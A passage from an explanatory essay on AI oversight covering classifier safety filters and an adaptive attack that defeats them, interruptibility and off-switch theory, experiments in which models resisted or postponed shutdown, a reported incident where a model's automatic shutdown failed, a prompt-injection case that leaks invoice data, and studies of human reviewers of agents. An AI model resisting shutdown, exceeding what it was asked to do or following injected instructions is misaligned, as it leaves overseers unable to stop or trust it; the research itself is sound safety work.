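The filter stopped almost all familiar attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma. A stronger setting can help, but it makes the model much less useful. On Qwen, raising the setting α from 0.01 to 1 lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 25 to 3 percent, but it also raised refusals of harmless test prompts from 29 to 77 percent and lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 56 to 38 percent. Even at the weaker setting, Qwen scored 13 percent on school mathematics, down from 25 percent without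 the filter.

A larger α makes this filter stricter, but it would let the delivery robot brake later because the robot's h is still positive as it approaches the wall. The language-model filter acts when h is already negative, after the boundary has been crossed, so a larger α requires a faster return to the safe region.

### A boundary drawn by a classifier

The robot's guarantee depends on physics that engineers can test and on a distance they can measure in meters. Text has no such distance. Adding one "not" can make a reply harmful, and a polite reply with the wrong drug dose may contain nothing that a classifier trained on tweets would label offensive.

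The unsafe region in these methods is therefore whatever the classifier marks as unsafe. Tran and colleagues say that their guarantee is conditional on the learned barriers and is not a strict worst-case guarantee for the generated text. Karnik and Bansal use the same classifier to define failure and to score the results, so an error in the classifier affects both the filter and the test. One of their examples of a successful correction is an inoffensive but nonsensical reply about being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

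A classifier's score can also be a poor measure of distance from the safety boundary. The classifier may give nearly the same confident score to everything on the safe side, with an abrupt change at the boundary. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found this problem in robots controlled from camera images and reduced it by penalizing steep changes in the score during training. This makes the score smoother, but it can't correct a boundary that is in the wrong place.

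The equations of motion are another weak point. Tran and colleagues assume that the filter can move the activations in any direction at each step, which is like assuming a robot can jump sideways. They limit the error by checking again at every token, but their proof covers only the local approximation. The proof also has no limit comparable to the pedestrian's top speed, because nobody knows how far a user's next message can move the model, and the adaptive attack shows how much this matters.

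Text is easier than driving in one respect, because software can hold back each reply until a check is complete. The stopping distance is then zero, since a reply that nobody has seen can't hurt anyone. This doesn't work if the words appear on the screen as the model writes them, or if the model controls something that can't simply stop.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines failure by outcomes instead of words. In a simulation, a language model steers a car using only a written description of the scene, and the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. With a one-billion-parameter filter trained on these outcomes, the car reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs. The rate was 44.4 percent with a similar model trained on another language model's assessment of each action, and 85.2 percent with a filter that had direct access to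 the true positions.

These results suggest that keeping a controller inside a safe region depends on whether somebody can measure the harm, not on whether the controller uses words. A bank balance or a distance can serve as a margin even when a language model makes the decisions. But Pandya and colleagues' method requires a simulator that reliably predicts outcomes, and nobody has one for how a conversation affects a depressed teenager.

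### What a statistical guarantee is worth

Defenders of learned boundaries can reply that the robots' guarantees are conditional too. The proof for Agarwal's arm assumes conditions that the real arm doesn't meet, yet the filter prevents most collisions. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that learned filters succeeded in more than 90 percent of runs in the setting they were trained for, compared with 58.5 percent for a hand-tuned barrier. The evidence for learned filters is experimental, but a robot's owner would probably still prefer one.

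Testers can also quantify the remaining uncertainty. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no failure, the true failure rate is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Like the bounds of Cheng and colleagues, this requires no knowledge of how the model works. A developer with such a figure knows more than one with only a few reassuring examples. A filter that stops most ordinary failures is worth having even if some attacks get through.

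This is a good argument for using the filters, but the figure holds only if the judge recognizes a failure. Like the error rates of a gate's classifier, the figure also doesn't carry over to new attacks. For Gemma, BarrierSteer's measured failure rate was zero on the nine familiar attacks and 53 percent on the adaptive one. A developer who publishes a statistical guarantee should therefore say who or what judged the replies and whether anyone was trying to break the filter.

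## Stopping an AI system that can anticipate the stop

Classical control theory assumes that the equations describing a system don't change because somebody is controlling it. A learned policy can break this assumption. If training rewarded it for finishing tasks, and a stop prevents it from finishing, it may behave differently when a stop seems likely. This matters most for the stop command, which Article 14 and most policy documents treat as the basic means of intervention.

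### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

A policy can learn through trial and error to avoid being stopped, without planning to. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, an operator shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If each trip counts as one step, going outside yields 0.5 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although the boxes outside are more important.

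Orseau and Armstrong call a policy safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, its choices approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They model an interruption as a temporary change in a robot's behavior rather than an event in its surroundings. During the interruption, the robot follows a fixed interruption policy, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff.

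Whether the interruptions leave a bias then depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table Q with the estimated value of each action in each state. After an action that earns a reward r, Q-learning moves its estimate toward

r + γ · (the highest Q of any action in the next state)

while Sarsa moves it toward

r + γ · (the Q of the action actually taken in the next state)

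where γ is the weight on future rewards. If the operator forces the robot to stand still in the next state, Q-learning still uses the best action the robot could have taken there. Sarsa uses the value of standing still, so it lowers its estimate for any action that leads to places where operators tend to step in.

In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, the discount factor γ is 0.5, and a robot can choose a reward of 0.9 per step where nobody will interrupt it or 1 per step where an operator might. Without interruptions, the total values of these options are 1.8 and 2. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the value of the second option falls below 1.75. Sarsa learns this lower value, so the robot avoids the operator, but Q-learning still estimates the value as 2. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely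 interruptible with a small change to its table updates, which then use an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

The proof for Q-learning requires that the robot can get from any state to any other, which is a version of formal controllability with the robot's own actions as the inputs. The robot must also keep trying every action in every state. If the stop button always worked, the robot might never explore the states beyond those where operators press it. The proof therefore assumes that the button sometimes fails, with a probability that shrinks over time. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, a press fails 10 percent of the time after 100 visits to a state and 1 percent after 10,000. Designers can make failures rarer, but the robot then learns more slowly. A stop button that sometimes fails may be acceptable in a simulator, but it is hardly acceptable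 in a warehouse with people in it.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly. Developers mostly use these methods when they train language models with reinforcement learning, so nobody can assume that those models are safely interruptible.

### An agent that is indifferent to its button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, consider an agent that plans ahead. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair or report broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other agents. Most of their analysis concerns one small part of this, an agent with a shutdown button.

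Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from its normal work and c from shutting down after someone presses the button. The chance of a press is one half, but the agent can give up 1 unit of utility to either prevent the press or make it certain. If c is 0, leaving the button alone yields an expected utility of 5 and preventing the press yields 9. If c is 20, leaving it alone yields 15 and causing the press yields 19. Leaving the button alone is best only if c is between 8 and 12, and this range narrows if the agent loses less utility by interfering.

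The agent's prospects change as it works, so no fixed c will stay in the range. Soares and colleagues examine a correction, based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, that gives the agent after a press exactly the utility it would have expected without one. The agent then shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. But it also plans as if nobody will ever press the button.

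If such an agent writes the software for a fleet of construction machines, it won't spend even a little effort on making them obey the shutdown command. Pressing the button would then stop the agent but not the machines. The agent may also have a reason to press its own button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects to get 5. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the compensation for a press is also 10, and the agent expects to get 10.

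Orseau and Armstrong's robot also learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. That is a sensible goal for a robot that sorts boxes. It has a drawback for an agent that can build other systems, as the construction example shows, because an agent that is indifferent to being stopped has no reason to keep the stop working.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has a reason to keep its off switch working. The robot is designed to satisfy the human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

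Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off yields 0. A human who always judges correctly would allow only the good action, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. In general, if the action is good with probability p, deferring beats acting when e is below 1 − p. The robot should therefore defer only to a human who makes fewer mistakes than it would by acting on its own.

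| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting yields | Deferring to a perfect human yields | Deferring beats acting while the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A robot that is 99 percent confident gains at most 0.1 by deferring, and even a careful human's mistakes can cancel that gain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational, but that if the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Yet according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), a very uncertain robot is too inefficient to be useful, even though it has a strong incentive to defer.

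High stakes strengthen the case for deferring over acting. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10, acting yields −34, so the robot would never act without permission. Deferring yields 6 − 46e, which beats switching off as long as the human errs in less than 13 percent of cases.

The game's main weakness is that the robot relies on its own confidence to decide whether to defer. It may therefore fail to defer when it is confident and wrong, which is the main case where people want an off switch. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.6 but the robot believes the probability is 0.99, and the human errs 10 percent of the time. The robot expects 9.8 from acting and 8.9 from deferring, so it acts. The true expected values are 2 for acting and 5 for deferring.

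Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty doesn't help if the programmers misdescribe what the system should be uncertain about. Their example is an agent that maximizes people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### Obedience and vigilance

A stop also depends on somebody asking for it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, include this condition in a property they call shutdown instructability. It requires obedience, meaning that the system shuts down whenever the human requests it, and vigilance, meaning that the human requests shutdown whenever it is needed. A vigilant human may also request shutdown when it isn't needed.

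If a bank's staff notice 80 percent of the situations in which an agent should stop, and the agent obeys 99.9 percent of their orders, it stops in just under 80 percent of those situations. Perfect obedience would raise that figure only to 80 percent. The agent also influences how vigilant its overseers are, for example through the reports it writes for them, so Carey and Everitt count vigilance as something the agent has to ensure.

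Even an agent that meets both conditions can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If the bank's agent handles all salary payments and nobody else knows how to make them, a vigilant manager may rightly decide not to stop it. Carey and Everitt point out this gap and note that their definition also does not rule out other manipulation, such as influencing a person's mood or instructions about other matters.

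### Reasons to expect resistance

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proved that an agent whose preferences meet six conditions will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press. If it prefers the outcome it expects with a press, it will try to cause one.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions the condition in such arguments that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards and not about whether it interfered with the button. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. Similarly, a shutdown request can convince an agent that carrying on is dangerous, and an agent that respects people's wishes will care about ignoring the request. Thorstad accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he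 says the existing arguments don't show that they would do so when carrying on would cause a catastrophe, unless somebody also shows that these systems would care very little about people's wishes.

Another argument, by Krakovna and Kramar (2023), is that many different goals fit the same training data, and if all of them are equally likely, most will make staying on the better choice in some unfamiliar situations. Thorstad replies that trained systems generalize from experience, so a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one either. This is a good reason to doubt that all the goals are equally likely, but it doesn't show what a particular model has learned about stop commands.

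Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to use training to remove the incentive to resist being stopped. In small grid worlds, they rewarded agents for having no preference between short and long runs while collecting as many coins as possible within each length. The agents learned both almost perfectly, but Thorstad argues that this neutrality makes them give up a lot of coins. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run, which the agent gets by postponing its shutdown, offers 9. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run. The neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 5 coins, yet it gets a perfect score for usefulness because the score compares it only with the best result for each length. It also still postpones its shutdown in half of its runs, so this training isn't enough for an operator who needs it to stop every time.

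*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) takes the opposite approach and proposes giving AI systems the goal of being shut down. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might misbehave to get people to press the shutdown button, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem.

### Whether current models stop when told to

Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose results Thorstad summarizes, gave 13 models a series of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

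The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent for o3, 0 for GPT-5 and 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that compliance took priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered its rate to 2 percent. A team at Google DeepMind added instructions on exactly how to comply and tested three models. None resisted in 1,000 runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 500 each with o3 and o4-mini.

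Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (*ShutdownMod*, 2026) tested seven newer models in more varied situations. They took records of agents at work, cut each one short, added a stop request and observed the model's response. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from their operator. The 63,000 tests drew on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and on SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions of real software developers. Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat.

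The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench. The last column comes from a separate test without signatures, in which the researchers hid a fake stop request in a file or query result that the agent read during its task. In that test, the correct response was to carry on.

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
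| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the model has to judge from the text whether the operator sent the request. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones, while Gemini obeyed most of both. With signatures, software can verify who sent a request, and Fable 5 complied every time.

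The wording of the stop message also affected compliance. In the Terminal-Bench tests without signatures, 3 percent of responses failed to comply when the message said a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, compared with 31 percent when it told the agent to stop because it had used 95 percent of its token budget. In one of the tests with signatures, Kimi took a budget message as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

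Even a low failure rate matters when a company runs many copies of an agent. If each of 1,000 copies independently has a 0.3 percent chance of ignoring a stop request, about three will carry on, and the chance that all of them stop is only 5 percent.

### A motive or confused instructions

The Google DeepMind team concluded that the models in the math experiment were mainly confused about whether the task or the shutdown took priority. The team ran another version in which the shutdown came after the models had finished the task, and all three models complied every time. A strong drive to survive should have made them resist in that version too.

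Some alignment researchers reply that the models don't need such a drive. A model that resists a stop because it has a task to finish is already reasoning as the theory predicts, even if a clear instruction can still override that reasoning. They expect the tendency to grow as developers train models on longer tasks.

According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind found that models hardly ever tried to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of a goal, which business prompts almost never do. But Dawn Song told Fortune that her team used no such language in experiments where models interfered with the shutdown of other models. Emphasis on a goal can't explain that result, though the models may still have misunderstood what the testers wanted.

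The ShutdownMod results support both explanations. Signatures greatly reduced non-compliance for most models, which suggests that doubt about the sender had caused much of it. In nearly a fifth of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing the shutdown, which looks like confusion. But 61 percent of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, or about 0.9 percent of all SWE-chat tests, came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was valid. In about a quarter of all non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model said that the task came first, though Biyani and colleagues caution that such statements don't establish a model's real motive.

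The evidence for a general drive to survive is weak, but there is good evidence that some models put an unfinished task ahead of a valid stop order. Clearer instructions and signatures should fix most of the confusion, but probably won't stop models from doing this. The tests covered only goals given in the models' prompts, and an agent that persuaded its operator never to request a shutdown would get a perfect score.

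### Halting a job without the model's cooperation

When a model in ShutdownMod chooses to stop, it only announces that choice, and no process ends. The tests therefore measure the model's disposition, meaning how it responds to a request, and would give the same results if the real off switch were broken. The channel, the machinery that carries out a stop, needs a separate test.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that doesn't depend on the model's disposition and can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), each time a job asks for more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if someone has marked it as stopped. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the system stores permissions temporarily, and OpenAI is working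 to shorten it. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again.

The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide how to respond. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert takes that long and somebody orders a halt immediately, the 35 seconds make up only 2 percent of the total. By the time the system stops, it may have left its recoverable set.

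An incident in September 2026 shows why the shutdown channel needs its own tests. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the shutdown had worked and taken 35 seconds, the run would have ended in under 20 minutes.

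A model's disposition still matters when the channel for stopping it is good, because people decide whether to use the channel partly based on the model's own reports. Control Room also covers only OpenAI's own research jobs. Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the highest rate of non-compliance on Terminal-Bench, has public weights, so its developer can't halt every copy.

### Stopping in the middle of an action

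A fast halt can interrupt an agent between two steps that must both happen. Suppose a bank's agent makes a transfer every 20 seconds, taking the money out of one account and paying it into another two seconds later. A halt at a random moment has a 10 percent chance of falling between the two steps, leaving the money in neither account. The bank can avoid this by having its payment software carry out both steps as a single operation.

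Physical work is harder to stop safely. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it receives a shutdown signal while constructing a building. If it stops controlling its heavy machinery immediately, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down what it has built so far, parts of the agent have to stay active for hours or days, during which it has a great deal of freedom.

Orseau and Armstrong's interruption policy is a better model than a bare halt because designers can specify what the system does after someone presses the button. For example, a crane could lower its load before cutting the power. But Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case where the system should prepare for a stop it knows about in advance, which they suggest may need a completely different solution.

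Allowing an agent to finish something first also makes compliance harder to judge. ShutdownMod counts every postponement as non-compliance. In one case, Kimi confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but postponed complying because it hadn't yet submitted a finished fix. Losing the fix would have been inconvenient but not dangerous. An agent in the middle of a database repair might have a much better reason to ask for ten more seconds, and a test that treats both cases alike would penalize the safer choice.

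The agent shouldn't decide how long it may take to stop, because a model that puts its task first could always find a reason to continue. Designers can write a short shutdown procedure for each kind of work and set a time limit, after which the channel cuts off the model's output even if the procedure is unfinished. For the bank's agent, the procedure might be to complete or reverse the current transfer within five seconds and start no new ones. An inspector could test the procedure by sending stop commands at many points in a transfer and checking the accounts each time.

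## Drivers and reviewers as the human part of the loop

Even a stop procedure that passes every test needs somebody to start it in time. Car engineers count on drivers to correct for some electronic faults, so they have to estimate how often drivers will act in time. Their safety standard, ISO 26262, therefore quantifies controllability.

### How ISO 26262 grades controllability

In a study of automatic lane centering, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, quotes the standard's definition of controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", who can be the driver, passengers or people near the car.

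Controllability in ISO 26262 is similar to whether the car is still in its recoverable set, but it depends on how many drivers would actually recover the car. A skidding car may be in its recoverable set because some combination of steering and braking would save it, even though most drivers wouldn't find that combination in time.

The controllability grades run from C0 to C3. C2 requires that at least 90 percent of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm, according to an annex to the standard quoted in Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. For C1, the threshold is 99 percent.

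Engineers also grade how severe the injuries could be (S0 to S3) and how often the car is in the situation (E0 to E4). The three grades determine the integrity level, from A to D, which sets how strictly engineers have to develop and test the system. If the grades add up to 10, the level is D; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is below 7 or any grade is zero, ordinary quality management is enough. The table shows the effect of controllability on a hazard that could kill (S3) in a very common situation (E4).

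| Grade | People who can usually avoid harm | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | practically everyone | none |
| C1 | at least 99% | B |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3 | fewer than 90% | D |

At level D, the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours of operation. Engineers can demand less of the electronics if they can rely more on drivers, so manufacturers have a reason to rate drivers generously.

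### What 20 successful drivers prove

One way to find the grade is to cause a harmless version of the fault on a test track and count how many unsuspecting drivers cope. Suppose all 20 drivers in a test do. The probability of this result would be 0.85^20, or about 0.04, if 85 percent of all drivers could cope, and 0.9^20, or about 0.12, if 90 percent could. With 95 percent confidence, the test therefore shows that at least about 85 percent of drivers can cope, but not that 90 percent can. An industry code of practice nevertheless accepts 20 out of 20 as sufficient for C2.

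To show that at least a share p of drivers can cope, with 95 percent confidence and no failures, a tester needs

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(p)

drivers. The last column of the table gives the chance of a flawless test if 99 percent of drivers can really cope.

| Share to show | Drivers needed, no failures | Drivers needed, one failure | Chance of a flawless test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 75% |
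| 99% | 299 | 473 | 5% |

A system that just qualifies for C1 would fail the 29-driver test for C2 one time in four. The test for C1 needs 299 drivers. Few manufacturers would recruit that many for one fault in one situation, and they may have to repeat the test if the system changes. Each driver can also be tested only once, because they would expect a fault the second time. In practice, experts often decide between C1 and C2 by judgment, so a C1 grade may be reasonable even if nobody has measured whether 99 percent of drivers can control the fault.

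### Taking back control from automation

These grades assume that the driver is paying attention. NHTSA's analysts examined five hazards of lane centering, including a sudden loss of the function. In cars that steer and control their speed while the driver keeps watch, four of the hazards needed integrity level B if the driver was engaged and level D if not. The fifth, in which the system itself steers the car out of its lane, needed level D in both cases.

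The analysts cite one study in which distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning sound or vibration, and others in which drivers took around 10 seconds to turn their attention back to the road. At 110 km/h, a car travels 21 m in 0.7 seconds and 306 m in 10. The studies measured different things, so the two times don't form a range. The grade depends less on the average driver than on the slowest 10 percent or 1 percent. Reaction time can also mislead, because drivers with more warning tend to take over later but handle the car better.

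Whether drivers can keep control also depends on where their hands are. *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving* (2021) reports tests with 61 people at up to 110 km/h, in which the steering suddenly pulled to one side. Drivers could recover from a pull of up to 1.7 newton-meters as long as they had one hand on the wheel. Even if all 61 had coped with such a pull, the test would have supported only the claim that 95 percent of drivers can, which is enough for C2 but not for C1.

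Attentive drivers can still be wrong about what the car is doing. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organization, describes three on-road studies in which drivers confused the car's modes. In one, a researcher who drove a Tesla for six months accidentally sped up several times when she meant to change lanes, because the automation lever was just below the turn signal. In another, alert, motivated drivers often mistook which mode the car was in. In the third, some drivers believed the car was steering when it wasn't, and noticed only when the car behaved unexpectedly or the researchers told them. None of this confusion led to a dangerous situation. The dashboard displayed the mode, so an engineer would have called it observable, but some drivers still didn't know which mode the car was in.

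The standard fits self-driving cars less well. NHTSA's analysts assigned C3 to all cars designed to drive without human help, some of which may have no steering wheel. *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025) objects that a component faces stricter requirements in an automated car even when it works and fails exactly as it does in a conventional one. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes replacing the grade for the driver's reaction with grades for the car's ability to fall back to a safe state and for how well people outside can predict what it will do.

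### People who approve an agent's actions

Someone who reviews the work of an AI agent usually has more time than a driver, but often has less information. Suppose a user asks an agent to check invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice data into a file. It then asks for permission to send this file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed and the file name looks normal, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

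In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on cases like this one. They divided 80 volunteers among four displays and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
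| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The advantage of the last display over the log is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

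Even with the best display, reviewers stopped only 76 percent of unsafe requests. If drivers averted a hazard at that rate, the hazard would be rated C3. The study's task may also have been easier than reviewing at work, because half the requests were unsafe and nobody reviewed for more than about 20 minutes. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe, reviewers who behaved the same way would refuse about 140 harmless requests in every 1,000. They would probably soon start approving requests more readily. People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

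A clearer display can make reviewers faster without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. They did worst on a question about whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money, getting it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

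The researchers then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy, but the increase in misplaced confidence was large, at 0.85 standard deviations. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach had seemed reasonable.

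People also approve things they never asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequences, such as spending money or deleting something.

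The standing rules reduced approval requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but they also gave less protection. About 60 percent of the unrequested actions went through, 20 percentage points more than when people approved each action. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a user may be glad that an agent did something extra. But an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so its protection depends on the user's judgment when the request appears.

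### Volume and trust

People in these studies looked at every request in front of them. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate from the leading AI companies' own reports that staff review less than 0.01 percent of internal agent activity. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Those 50 may be the right ones to read if the software that filters the flags picks out the worst cases, but staff can't tell whether it does from those 50 alone.

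Small-scale users have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the user couldn't tell from the approval request what would happen. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

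A long record of approvals is weak evidence that a person trusts an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. It recommends that requests state whether an action can be undone, so that people can save their attention for actions that can't be. Even refusing requests left one practitioner unsure whether the agent was still respecting the limit, because it tried another approach after several refusals.

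Misplaced trust can lead reviewers to skip checking altogether. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the reviewer was an AI model that could look up facts before accepting a draft. When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30 percent, the model looked something up in all 40 reviews. When they gave a rate of 3 percent, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40. Based on the times given in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of extra work later. People may react less strongly, but they have the same incentive to check less when they expect few errors.

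### Four conditions for effective oversight

These failures have different causes, so they need different remedies. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power means that the overseer can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives none.
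- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including that there is a risk and what would avert it.
- Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk.

They argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, much as the tracing condition does in the account of meaningful human control.

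Causal power corresponds to the inputs in control theory, and epistemic access corresponds to functional observability. Self-control and fitting intentions have no counterpart, because control theory assumes that the controller will do its job. The studies of reviewers suggest that this assumption often fails. Hossain and colleagues' better displays improved epistemic access, but reviewers who had all the facts still approved a quarter to a third of the unsafe requests. More information is also unlikely to help a fatigued developer who approves everything. Sterz and colleagues' example for self-control is a person monitoring a fleet of automated vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. A bank that pays its reviewers per case closed may weaken their intentions, with a similar result.

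The conditions also affect each other. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had a choice. An employer who makes staff approve decisions they cannot really change may therefore also give them less reason to learn how the system works.

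Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to reduce the risk, not perfect knowledge, but they don't say how much is enough. Overseeing an agent can require more knowledge than anyone has. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably reveal an agent's errors, and that people need to be more closely involved while it works. But Manheim and Homewood point out that supervising a model's code changes in real time may be meaningless, because even the developers often don't understand what a change to complex software will do.

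### How much correction one person can supply

An overseer who meets all four conditions can still have too few ways to respond. In the 1950s, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described this limit in his law of requisite variety. Suppose D disturbances can occur, and no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. A controller with R responses then cannot reduce the number of outcomes below D/R.

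Suppose an agent that writes repayment plans for a bank can make eight different mistakes, each of which needs its own correction. A reviewer with all eight corrections can fix every plan, but a reviewer with only two will still get at least four different outcomes, at most one of which is right.

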